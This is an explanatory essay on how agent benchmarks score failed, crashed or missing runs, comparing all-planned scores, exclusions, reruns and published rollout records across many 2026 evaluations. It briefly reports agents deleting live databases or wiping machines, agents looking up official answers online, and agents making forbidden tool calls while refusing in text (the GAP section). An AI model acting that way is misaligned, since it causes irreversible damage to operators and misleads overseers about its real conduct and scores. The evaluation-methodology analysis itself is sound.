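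Some agents did serious damage in these tasks, such as deleting live copies of a database or wiping a machine to force it back into its cluster. If evaluators excused attempts they couldn't grade, an agent could score better by destroying a server than by leaving it half repaired, since *InfraBench* gives partial credit. In a benchmark of this size, a single attempt is worth up to 2.8 points, more than the 1.2 points that separated the agents in second and third place. However, counting every run would penalize an agent as much for a network card that happened to fail midway as for one it had disabled.

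### The evaluator's own rate limit

Critics of the all-planned score object that it can penalize an agent for the evaluator's mistakes. If a harness exceeds a rate limit and a tenth of its runs fail, the agent may lose a tenth of its score. Evaluators can also mistake failed calls for the agent's own behavior.

The effect would have been large in the experiment in which Lin and colleagues lost 194 runs to infrastructure failures. With the Qwen Code harness, the Qwen model received scores for 51 of 99 scenarios when it judged supplied evidence and for 58 of 99 when it had to gather the evidence itself. Even if all its scored answers had been correct, its all-planned scores would have been about 52% and 59%. Missing runs alone would have ranked it below every agent whose accuracy they reported and made it seem seven points better at gathering evidence than at judging it, so Lin and colleagues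 were right to withhold its accuracy.

Supporters of the all-planned score can reply that evaluators should print the number of failures beside it, broken down by cause. Readers could then interpret a score of 54% differently if the ten missing cells were all rate-limit errors than if the agent ran out of memory ten times. Assigning a cause still takes judgment, but a mistake would not change the score. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, already ask clinical trial researchers to report how many participants each group lost or excluded after randomization, and why.

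*Accelerate Bench* comes close to this standard. For eight agents with three runs on each of 32 tasks, it filled all 768 places and reported what happened to the runs it didn't score:

| Reason a run has no score | Runs |
|---|---|
| API failure after all retries | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancellation | 108 |
| Infrastructure runtime error | 18 |
| Error of unclear origin | 4 |
| Missing result or fault in the grader | 4 |
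| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |

The table combines all eight agents, so it doesn't show whether one provider caused most of the API failures. CONSORT would require separate counts.

The reply has limits. If the evaluators had allowed only one attempt per place, the first four kinds of failure could have put zeros in as many as 345 of the 768 places, and a table of causes would not have made the resulting score useful. Instead, they continued or replaced the interrupted runs. They chose which three runs counted by completion time and run status, never by score. A fixed denominator is therefore compatible with reruns if the evaluator can't use them to pick better results. The team still had some discretion, because it decided when to schedule replacements based on coverage and API availability.

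## The view that failures outside the agent should be excluded or rerun

Researchers who hold this view think that a benchmark should measure the agent and that a zero caused by a provider outage gives no information about the agent. They would leave such runs out of the score or, preferably, repeat them until every cell has a result.

Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks when everything works, but outages stop 15% of its runs at random. Its score over all planned runs will be about 51%, so it ranks below an agent that solves 55% and loses no runs. If the evaluator repeats the test on a day without outages, the order reverses, although neither agent has changed. Adding more runs under the original conditions doesn't help, because the score just gets closer to 51%.

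Excluding the lost runs does much less harm. The margin of error grows by about 8%, but the score stays centered on 60% as long as the outages are random. Rerunning them also restores the lost precision and keeps the tasks the same for every agent.

Outages matter to someone waiting for a refund, but they depend on the provider and the week. A company can measure them more cheaply than by running agent tasks, and can reduce them with retries or a higher rate limit. If a report gives a 60% success rate for runs without outages and a 15% outage rate, the company can estimate the result under its own conditions, which it can't do from the combined success rate of 51% alone.

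Faults in the test environment can matter as much as outages. The containers in Terminal-Bench 2.0 lacked a software package that Claude Code needed, which caused the agent to crash. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the model developer Z.ai installed the package and fixed other faults in the containers. These fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

### Orders of zero in MANGO Arena

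A failed call can also look like a decision. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested language models on a supply chain with a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, each run by a separate agent. In each of 12 periods, every agent decides how much to order or, for the supplier, how much to produce. Three small models each played six games, using three sequences of customer demand with and without a fire at the supplier's plant, for a total of 288 decisions per model.

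Amar wanted to measure the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. The bullwhip ratio is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. The software also blocked and counted rule violations, such as orders that a company couldn't pay for.

In the first round, 22 of the 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, as did 8 of the 288 calls to GPT-6 Luna. The software recorded each failed call as an order of zero and a rule violation, which inflated the measures of order variance and rule violations. If a company orders 12 units in every period, its orders have a variance of zero, but a single failed call raises the variance to 11.

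The violation counts were even more misleading. The third model, GLM 5.3 Flash, had no failed calls and seven real violations. In the final results, DeepSeek and Luna had one real violation each. Counting failed calls as violations gave DeepSeek at least 22 in the first round and Luna at least 8, so GLM, which had the most real violations, would have appeared to have the fewest.

Luna's failures occurred because the harness exceeded the account's limit of 20 requests per minute, and they stopped once it stayed within the limit. DeepSeek's occurred because its replies reached a cap of 4,000 output tokens. Amar raised the cap to 12,000 and ran the games again, but seven calls still failed. In each, the model used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. The prompts were ordinary and only about 1,000 tokens long, so Amar doubts that a larger cap would help.

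Luna's failures are a clear case for reruns because the evaluator caused them and could prevent them. DeepSeek's are harder to classify. Amar chose the cap, and tripling it reduced the failures from 22 to 7, but an agent that reasons for 12,000 tokens without placing an order has arguably failed at its job.

Amar changed the software to record failed calls separately from violations, and recommends that evaluators always distinguish a decision from a missing one. MANGO Arena now logs the cause and output length of each failed call, prints a reliability table beside the results, and keeps replaced runs. The paper doesn't describe a similar correction to the bullwhip ratio, so DeepSeek's seven missing orders may still count as zeros there. The effect is probably small, because DeepSeek ordered nothing in more than 100 of its 288 decisions.

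Amar couldn't exclude just the failed calls, because every later period of a game depends on the earlier orders. Excluding every game with a failed call wouldn't have worked either, because a game takes 48 calls. At DeepSeek's initial failure rate of 7.6%, only about one game in fifty would finish without a failure if failures were independent. For runs this long, evaluators have to retry the call or repeat the game.

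Repeating a game can change the result greatly. Luna's games with the fire had no failed calls in either round, so the two rounds differ only because the model's replies vary. In one of these games, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second, with the same prompts, settings and customer demand. In an earlier draft, Amar blamed failed calls for Luna's first-round results, but the games without failures showed this explanation was incomplete.

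### Rules for a fair rerun

An evaluator who can choose between 8.0 and 134.2 can greatly change the reported result, so careful protocols restrict the choice. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine systems in which a main agent delegates work to other agents. In one mode the main agent receives their reports one at a time while it is still working, and in the other it receives them all together. Each system had 600 planned runs per mode, three on each of 200 tasks.

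Zeng and colleagues score every run they validly can, so a wrong result or an exhausted budget counts against the agent. They rerun an attempt only if a documented infrastructure fault prevented scoring, and they keep the task, model, mode, repetition number and settings the same. Each cell contributes exactly one valid score, never the best of several valid attempts. If a cell stays empty, they don't enter a zero, and they report how many tasks and runs the average covers.

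These rules matter for the paper's main comparison. Average success was 29.7% when reports arrived together and 26.0% when they arrived one at a time. If outages had stopped 75 of each system's 600 one-at-a-time runs, counting those runs as zeros could have produced the whole difference.

Evaluators should define the failure categories in advance because people tend to look for technical faults in bad results. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and one run in ten produces a harmless server warning. An evaluator who checks only the failed runs for warnings, and repeats those that have one, will repeat 5% of all runs. Half of the repeats succeed, so the score rises from 50% to 52.5%. The score would stay at 50% if the evaluator ignored harmless warnings or repeated every run that had one.

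Choosing the better of two valid runs has a similar effect. *Accelerate Bench* ran Hy4-Preview three times on its 32 tasks, and the overall score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Keeping the better of two such scores would add about 2.5 points on average. Tencent developed both the model and the benchmark, so it is especially important that the evaluators don't choose runs by score.

The first version of *Accelerate Bench* also shows why evaluators should publish the number of runs they replaced. Getting 768 scored runs took 1,195 attempts, mostly because of API failures and cancellations. Without the table of unscored runs, readers would see full coverage and might assume the evaluation had gone smoothly.

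However, the settings weren't quite identical, because the evaluators could continue an interrupted run from its saved history and each continuation got a fresh eight hours. In an early set of 91 continuations, ten took more than eight hours when combined with the original run. The extra time was also unevenly distributed, since 16 of the 32 scored runs of the model Kimi K3 were continuations. Kimi K3 still finished eleventh of twelve.

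Version 1.1 has a stricter rule. If an infrastructure or API failure stops a run without a valid result, the evaluators replace it with a new run that they specified in advance and use the new result, whatever it is. They also removed three candidate tasks whose graders gave every program a zero. Removing them can't favor any agent, because it applies to all agents and doesn't depend on what any of them did.

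*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule. It asks models to make hiring, lending and medical triage decisions about fictional people whose names suggest different races and genders. Each decision takes a single call. If the call fails or the reply is malformed, the script records an empty decision, and a later pass requests it again. A recovered decision then has two rows in the trace file. The loader, which reads the file for analysis, drops the failed row and reports how many duplicates it dropped.

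| | Zeng and colleagues | *Accelerate Bench*, version 1.1 | Morla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a new attempt | Documented infrastructure fault that prevents scoring | Infrastructure or API failure without a valid result | Failed or malformed reply |
| Counts against the agent | Wrong results, exhausted budgets | Wrong output, exhausted memory, timeouts | Not applicable, since no answer is correct |
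| Result used | The one valid score | The replacement, whatever its result | The usable reply |
| Record of the failed attempt | Kept for review | Released with the benchmark | Row remains in the trace file |

The looser rule treats an outage and a garbled reply alike, so a model that garbled a tenth of its replies would look as reliable in the final data as one that never did. In a benchmark of task success, this would hide real failures. The rule is defensible in a study of fairness, which compares decisions across names, unless a model garbles its replies more often for some names than for others. It can't have affected this study's results much, because only three cells needed recovery out of 7,909 decisions.

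Code that reduces several rows to one also needs testing. An earlier version of Morla and colleagues' analysis mistakenly kept only the last of several valid calls for each profile and group. This discarded two thirds of the main model's data in one test and produced a *p*-value of 0.063, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The apparent effect vanished when all the calls were included. The software now automatically checks for this mistake.

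Morla and colleagues were stricter about larger gaps. When rate limits cut off collection partway through four combinations of model, domain and prompt, they excluded all four entirely and listed them. Otherwise, they would have averaged over only the profiles that happened to finish first.

### Filtered errors and graded timeouts on Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues excluded roughly 27% of the Terminal-Bench runs from their analysis without rerunning them. They kept only runs that ended in a pass, a finished but wrong answer, or an agent timeout.

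They call this filter conservative, and it is in the sense that no unexplained error counts against an agent. But it can also excuse an agent that caused the error. If an agent uses up the container's memory and the harness reports a sandbox crash, the filter drops the run, whereas *Accelerate Bench* would score it as a failure. Zeng and colleagues also assume the opposite and excuse a run only after documenting a fault.

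Timeouts stayed in the analysis because they say something about the agent's speed. Suppose 100 runs produce 50 passes, 20 wrong answers and 30 timeouts, and 11.8% of the timeouts pass once the harness grades the remaining files, as on Terminal-Bench:

| Treatment of the 30 timeouts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count all as failures | 50.0% |
| Grade the remaining files | 53.5% |
| Exclude | 71.4% |

Grading the files adds a few points, but excluding the timeouts would add more than twenty. Even researchers who want to exclude infrastructure failures therefore have good reason to keep timeouts. But whether a run times out depends partly on the evaluator's choices. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit to 32 times its normal length, most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared.

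### Relying on the evaluator's classification

If an evaluator excludes a quarter of the runs, the score's accuracy depends heavily on whether those runs failed for outside reasons. Suppose an agent scores 60% after the evaluator excludes 27% of its runs. If a tenth of the excluded runs were the agent's own failures, its score should have been 57.9%. If half were, it should have been 50.6%, and if all were, 43.8%. Buchanan and colleagues report a single excluded share for all agents combined, so readers can't tell whether the exclusions helped some agents more than others.

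Reruns don't remove this problem. If an evaluator mistakes an agent's crash for an outage and repeats the run, the agent gets another chance. On any single task, repeating the run until one counts gives the same expected success rate as discarding the crashes. But reruns also bring coverage back to 100%, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

Supporters of exclusion can reply that other people can check the classification. Zeng and colleagues had people review 405 randomly chosen runs, and the reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 96.6% of the scored items. All the disagreements came from infrastructure failures, which the team fixed before rerunning every affected run. Without that review, some technical faults would have distorted the agents' scores, so mistakes in classification can lower scores as well as raise them. Checking a random sample also takes much less work than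 checking every run.

Most failures may also be easy to label. In the table from *Accelerate Bench*, only 4 of the 1,195 runs ended in an error that the evaluators couldn't attribute. Some of the other labels could still be wrong, though, and the table doesn't show how often the evaluators checked them.

Better logs won't settle every case, because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether to count it. In version 1.1 of *Accelerate Bench*, Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks after flagging the sessions as cybersecurity or biology content. Claude Code would normally have switched to an older Claude model and continued, but the benchmark's gateway sent every request to Opus 5.5, so the runs ended. The provider's classifiers, the content of the sessions and the evaluator's gateway all contributed to these failures.

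The evaluators counted all three runs as failures, which gave Opus 5.5 a score of 59.4%, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the other 29 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 65.6%. Judging by the published figures, Sonnet 5.5 scored about 68% on those tasks, a gap of roughly two and a half points. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, would have let the older model finish and counted its result like any other. *Accelerate Bench* gives both scores for Opus 5.5 and names the three tasks, so readers who disagree with the classification can use the other figure.

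## The view that the full record should be published with its scoring rule

Researchers who hold this view think that no single treatment of failed runs suits every question. A company that wants to know how often its customers will get a refund has good reason to count an outage as a failure, as does a researcher comparing two models to leave it out. An engineer trying to make the system more reliable may want to look only at the outages. A single percentage serves only one of these people. If the evaluator publishes every run and the rule that produced the percentage, the others can calculate what they need.

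Readers can calculate a score of either 54% or 60% from Agent A's counts in the earlier example. With the records of its ten unscored cells, they could also apply a rule the evaluator never considered, such as excusing rate-limit errors but not memory crashes.

Evaluators who hold the other two views also need such a record. Those who count every planned run need it to break failures down by cause, and those who exclude outside failures need it so that others can check the exclusions. Publishing the record doesn't settle which score goes at the top of a leaderboard, so this view mostly complements the other two.

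Runs are also hard to recreate later. Masters and colleagues point out that researchers often discover a question only after seeing how agents behave, when the runs needed to answer it are gone. After SWE-bench appeared, several teams rebuilt similar harnesses and paid for new runs to study tool design, data contamination or typical failures. New runs may also differ from the old ones because models, scaffolds and software libraries change quickly.

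### The parts of a rollout card

Masters and colleagues call their format a rollout card. It is a folder of files with four main parts, which the table illustrates with an invented refund benchmark.

| Part | Contents | Refund benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | Task, messages, tool calls and results, files, times, errors | All tool calls, the final order database, one rate-limit error |
| View | The fields that one analysis reads | The final database and the status of each run |
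| Reporting rule | The procedure that turns the view into a score, with its version and settings | Correct refunds divided by scored cells |
| Drops manifest | Everything the analysis ignored, filtered out or merged | Messages and times ignored; ten runs filtered out |

The run record stores a failure as a change of status, so a crash leaves a row in the file. In many of the 50 repositories that the team audited, a crashed run is dropped before anyone counts it. The record also includes a change log that evaluators can add to but not edit. If they relabel a crash from "agent error" to "infrastructure failure", the log keeps the old label, the new one, the person or program that made the change, and the reason.

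Masters and colleagues separate the view from the reporting rule because a difference in either can change the score. One analyst may look only at the agent's final message while another looks at the database. Two analysts who both look at the database may still disagree on whether a partial refund counts.

The drops manifest matters most for failed runs, because it lists the runs that a score leaves out. Software can write part of it by logging which fields the scoring script reads, but the evaluator has to explain what can't be learned without the omitted data. For example, if a script reads only rewards and final statuses, the evaluator should note in the manifest that readers can't calculate how long the tasks took from those fields.

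The team built the format into ERGON, its open-source software for reinforcement learning, but any harness can write the same files. The team also converted existing public data to the format and released 21 datasets. Seventeen contain traces, although five of these cover one-step tasks such as multiple-choice questions. The other four contain only material such as labels, partial logs or submitted answers, so they support fewer new analyses.

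### What re-analysis of old records found

Masters and colleagues tested their idea on data that other researchers had released. The best-known result concerns GAP, a benchmark that gives agents harmful requests and checks both what they write and which tools they call. The written response was safe in 4,855 runs, but in 1,002 of them (20.6%) the agent made a forbidden tool call. The agent visibly refused the request in 997 of those 1,002 runs, so a grader that read only the text would have passed those runs.

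Masters and colleagues present this as an analysis that the original paper didn't include. That seems doubtful, because the GAP paper's subtitle is "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety in LLM agents", and its data file already had a field for the gap between the two. The example still shows that outsiders can check such a figure without running any agent, but the original researchers probably saved both labels because they were interested in this question.

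Two other cases are better examples of unplanned reuse. The logs of COPRA, an agent that proves mathematical theorems, cover 908 attempts at competition problems. All 44 one-step attempts succeeded, compared with 74 of the other 864. Hard problems take more steps, and an unsuccessful search continues until something stops it, so these figures don't show that longer searches cause failure. The logs omit the failed branches of each proof, so nobody can use them to find where the searches went wrong.

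The other case is Tree-of-Thought, a method in which a language model explores several partial solutions. On 20 crosswords, dropping unpromising branches raised the average reward from 0.32 to 0.44 and cut the number of distinct actions from about 49 to 29. The reduction in actions would not have been visible from the final rewards alone. Masters and colleagues chose their cases from a larger pool, in which most public releases kept only final outputs.

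They also kept the saved outputs fixed and changed only the scoring:

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Different test programs or ways of extracting the answer | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Different test programs or ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Four graders, including exact rules and model judges | 4.2 points |
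| τ-bench (customer service) | Final database, or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | Above the median, or gold medal | 20.9 points |

Changing the grader on τ-bench also reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent that reaches the right result by an unexpected route can pass a grader that checks the database but fail one that checks its tool calls. Both graders are defensible, so a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell what the agent did well.

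The MLE-bench result is less surprising, since anyone would expect gold medals to be rarer than above-median scores. The same submissions score 34.2% if they have to beat the median and 13.3% if they have to earn a gold medal. The two figures measure different things, and they mislead only if someone publishes them without defining success.

Neither of these large changes involved failed runs. Only the SWE-bench Verified comparison varied the treatment of missing results, and it changed the gap between the two systems by just 2.3 points. The experiments therefore support publishing the reporting rule in general, but provide much less evidence on how often the treatment of failures changes a conclusion.

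### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large project, has already published its records. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under two dollars each. The team released the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The project's harness automatically saves every model call and tracks tokens and costs.

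There was too much text for people to read, so Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behavior that researchers describe. They applied it to 1,634 runs from three benchmarks and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. Checking only flagged runs shows how often the flags were right, but not how many cases Docent missed.

In eight cases on AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, an agent found the official answer on Hugging Face or in a paper. In a flight-booking task, agents used the wrong credit card. A benchmark may give zero both to an agent that uses the wrong card and to one that declines to answer, although a customer would see a large difference.

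The logs also revealed mistakes by the people who built the tests. A scaffold in the official τ-bench repository included test tasks among the examples it showed the agent. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and removed the results. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate marker. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

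In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. A harness that records only success or failure would score these runs zero, the same as any other failure. However, the obstacles probably caused fewer than 40% of the failures, because an agent can recover from a browser crash and then fail for another reason.

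*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the leaderboard had grown to 26,597 runs by April 2026, and that the team had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. The article estimates that eight runs per cell would raise the original cost to about $320,000, and argues that evaluators should publish reusable records so that others don't pay for the same runs again. The EvalEval Coalition's shared format, Every Eval Ever, has converters for logs from Inspect and other harnesses. Researchers can use an old log to answer a new question about the same run, but they still have to pay for more runs to measure how much an agent's results vary.

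### A record for each call and each cell

A useful record needs more detail than a transcript of the conversation. It should include the model version the provider actually served, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several providers, could also serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name.

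The record should contain two measurements of time for each call. Zhu and colleagues saved both the wait measured by their own software and the processing time reported by the model server. For one call on AGIBenchmark, the wait was 3,228 seconds but the processing time was only 811, because the computer had slept for about 40 minutes with its lid closed. If they had recorded only the wait, the model would have looked four times slower than it was.

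The exact text of a model's replies also matters. Zhu and colleagues could explain the failures of the small Nemotron model because they had kept its unparsed tool calls as text. A log that recorded only "no tool call" would have suggested that the model had stopped attempting tool calls. Six of the model's logs were missing a reply, and the team reported the gaps without guessing what the replies contained.

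Suppose that one of Agent A's ten unscored cells is a task to refund a duplicate charge. The fifth call works, but then the harness exceeds the provider's rate limit. This invented record shows the fifth call and the last attempt at the sixth:

| Field | Call 5 | Call 6, second retry |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | model-a | model-a |
| Model version served | model-a, November 3 | not returned |
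| Time sent | 14:02:11 | 14:02:51 |
| Wait measured by the harness | 8.4 s | 0.3 s |
| Processing time from the provider | 7.9 s | not returned |
| Retry number | 0 | 2 |
| New input tokens | 1,150 | not returned |
| Cached input tokens | 9,200 | not returned |
| Visible output tokens | 85 | not returned |
| Reasoning tokens | 640 | not returned |
| Raw reply | Tool call to look up the order | "Rate limit exceeded" |
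| Error | none | 429, too many requests |

A token count marked "not returned" is different from a count of zero. If a call times out, the provider may have generated thousands of tokens that never reached the harness, and recording zero would omit them.

The harness then reruns the task once, with the same result. A second table describes the whole cell:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned cell | Agent A, duplicate charge, basic version, repetition 2 |
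| First run | Stopped at call 6 by the rate limit |
| Second run | Stopped at call 1 by the rate limit |
| State left behind | First run: charge found, no refund issued; second run: no change |
| Grader's result | none |
| Final status | Infrastructure failure after one rerun |
| Reporting rule | Leave the cell out of the average and report coverage |

A reader who wants to count every planned cell can change the last row and enter a zero. One who wants worst-case bounds can count the cell as a zero in the lower bound and a success in the upper. Grading what the first run left behind also gives a zero, because the agent hadn't issued the refund. None of these calculations requires another call to the model.

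The final status is based on AGIBenchmark, which keeps four situations apart:

- The run received a score, including runs that exhausted their budget or ended with an unreadable tool call.
- An infrastructure failure ended the run.
- The run never started.
- The condition doesn't apply to the task.

The last category keeps analysts from mistaking runs that were never planned for failed ones. AGIBenchmark uses its two runs with ambiguous replies on only 12 of its 24 tasks. A spreadsheet with a row for each task and a column for each of the four possible runs would have 96 cells per model, 24 of them empty by design. If an analyst counted the empty cells as failures, a model that succeeded in all 72 real runs would score 75%.

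Zhu and colleagues planned to report lower and upper bounds for any cell that still had no score after its rerun. All 1,080 cells received a score, so the study didn't test its categories for missing runs, although their design is sensible.

### Re-scoring, replaying and rerunning

Re-scoring applies a grader to saved results. AGIBenchmark's harness saves the final state of each task before grading begins, so a crash in the grader can't destroy it. After the evaluation, Zhu and colleagues had a second scoring program written from the task descriptions and applied it to all 1,080 runs. For every run, the two programs gave the same result on whether the agent had reached its goal.

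The two programs disagreed on 12 other judgments, such as whether the agent's report matched the evidence. The new program had misread the task description in nine of them, and the original had been too lenient in the other three. The team corrected those three without repeating any run. Claude Code wrote the second program and had also helped build the first, so the two programs could share a mistake.

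After seeing the scores, Zhu and colleagues used the saved logs to examine what agents did when a tool's reply left it unclear whether an action had worked. This happened in 310 runs, and in 235 of them the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully repeated the action. They labeled the analysis as post hoc.

Replaying a run means repeating the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment, without calling the model. Researchers do this when nobody saved the state they need, or to find out what would have happened had the agent acted differently at some point. A replay can go wrong even when the actions are identical. Liu and Lu tested this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) with 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps such as email and music services.

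They replayed each run twice with the declared settings, including the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers. They then replayed it twice more, resetting the random numbers before every step. A replay was acceptable if the printed output, the changes to the databases, and the grader's verdict and test counts all matched the original. Liu and Lu also calculated what would happen with weaker requirements:

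| What had to match in both replays | Declared settings | Random numbers reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the rejected replays differed only slightly. Under the declared settings, the first difference in 25 of the 29 rejections was the expiry time of a login credential in the printed text. In 24 of those 25, the databases and the verdict still matched at the end. The remaining run did not finish even with a ten-minute limit, and Liu and Lu kept it as unknown. The other four rejected replays produced the right output and verdict but left different data in the databases, which an evaluator who compared only verdicts would have missed.

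Resetting the random numbers is not a general solution, because it can change how the apps behave. One agent had logged in 20 times. In the replay with the declared settings, the app issued 20 different credentials, but in the replay with resets it issued the same one each time. Both replays passed every check. Liu and Lu then added commands that logged the agent out and used the first credential again. It still worked in the replay with the declared settings, but the app rejected it in the replay with resets, because logging out had cancelled the only credential.

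The 71 runs came from one old model, GPT-4o, and an old version of AppWorld, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. In a smaller test with 12 cases from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, all replays matched. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by saving the final databases and files, which lets them re-score a run without reconstructing it.

Rerunning calls the model again and can produce a different run even with the same seed. An accident during the AGIBenchmark evaluation repeated 11 runs. The three pairs that ran on the same machine were identical, token for token. The other eight pairs ran on machines with different graphics driver versions, and all eight differed. In five of them, either the score changed or only one of the two runs gave the agent a planned correction to its task. A rerun can fill an empty cell, but it can't recover what the lost run would have contained.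 The record should also include the hardware and driver for each attempt.

### Privacy, leaked tasks and selective reporting

Traces can contain customer records, passwords or copyrighted files. Rollout cards therefore allow evaluators to publish a redacted trace, restrict access, or release only derived results or metadata, as long as they state what they withheld and why. A company that can't publish any messages can usually still report failures by publishing the status, error code, times and token counts of each run. Readers could then recalculate the score under another treatment of failures, but they would have to trust the company's classification of each error.

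Published traces can also reveal a test's answers. Agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found official answers online, and successful traces would give future agents another place to find them. The traces could also end up in training data. For this reason, Liu and Lu didn't publish their complete archive, which contains protected material from AppWorld. They released summary tables, redacted programs and version numbers instead. Zhu and colleagues provide their code and raw logs only on request, after checks on confidentiality and licensing. These restrictions are reasonable, but they prevent outsiders from checking a result without the researchers' cooperation.

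Some information never reaches the evaluator. Zhu and colleagues could save their models' reasoning because they hosted open-weight models themselves, but many commercial providers return only the number of reasoning tokens. Even a complete log of the seven DeepSeek calls in MANGO Arena that produced no order can't show whether the model was close to a decision or stuck in a loop.

Storage is a minor problem. In the data that Masters and colleagues released, a run takes up about 91 kilobytes for τ-bench and 4 megabytes for MAESTRO, a benchmark of agents that work in teams. At those rates, the 21,730 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would take up between 2 and 87 gigabytes. Storing that much data costs very little compared with the $40,000 spent on the runs. Full copies of containers would take far more space, but evaluators can instead save the files that changed and a digest of the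 original image.

The most serious objection is that a complete-looking record can still be selective. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't prevent researchers from choosing a favorable metric or leaving out unfavorable results. A folder with 100 well-documented runs looks the same whether the evaluator ran the evaluation once or ran it five times and published the best set. Offering several reporting rules can make selection easier. In the earlier example, the developers of Agents A and B could each correctly report that their own agent leads by quoting the rule that favors it.

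Evaluators can reduce this problem by fixing the list of cells and one main rule before they start. Zhu and colleagues recorded their main measure and denominators eight days before they froze the software and began collecting results. Their software checked digital fingerprints of the code and would not start if anything had changed. Anyone with the plan could therefore have seen that a cell was missing. But outsiders can't verify that a plan came first if it stays on the researchers' own computers, so the researchers would also need to publish it, or at least its fingerprint, before the first run.

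## Does a failure belong to the agent or to its surroundings?

Evaluators can exclude outside failures only if they can recognize them. The *Accelerate Bench* team could label nearly all of its unscored runs, but other teams have had more trouble. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, examined 746 failed runs. In 141 of them, the harness or the environment failed before the agent took a step. In another 79, about one in ten, the trace had too little evidence for a confident label.

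*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming the agent. One method is differential testing, in which an evaluator changes the agent, the harness or the environment one at a time and checks whether the failure depends on the agent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) describes four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark that timed out whatever the agent did. The converted version of the benchmark never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, but a single run would have shown only that the agent ran out of time.

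Fixed rules label failures consistently, but they can repeat the same error. *Context2Agent Bench* checks possible causes in a set order and assigns each failure to the first one that fits. It checks for harness faults first, including sandbox timeouts, so a timeout would count as the harness's fault even if the agent's code had caused it. Human judgment is more flexible but less consistent. When two people sorted 200 failed runs into 12 types for Shi and colleagues, their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels like these can show which failures are common, but they are a weak basis for removing individual runs from a score.

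### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes a controlled test of one cause of failure. The company had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount it guarantees and another for the ceiling at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so the software could kill a container whose memory use briefly exceeded that amount. The sandbox provider behind the official leaderboard tolerates such spikes.

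The team then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict one to no ceiling at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It published error rates for three of them:

| Resource ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount (strict) | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no clear change (*p* = 0.40) |
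| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Tripling the ceiling clearly reduced the errors, but it didn't clearly reduce the number of failed tasks. Scores up to that point differed by just under two points, and a *p*-value of 0.40 means that differences this large would often arise by chance. Anthropic looked at the crashed runs and found that most would have failed anyway, because the agent had hit the memory limit while exploring and wasn't close to a solution. The statistics alone don't prove this, because if half of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded, the score would have risen by 1.85 points, about the size of the differences the team dismissed as noise.

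Above three times the recommended amount of memory, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, those runs would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. The rest probably came from runs that hadn't crashed before but now had enough memory for a different approach, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests, which means the extra memory made the tasks easier. Anthropic reports a significance test for the whole six-point gain but not for this last part, so the exact point at which extra memory starts making the tasks easier is uncertain.

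An error message alone doesn't show whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure. In the task *bn-fit-modify*, which requires fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. An evaluator who excludes every memory crash would therefore excuse the first approach, even though one that needs less memory was available.

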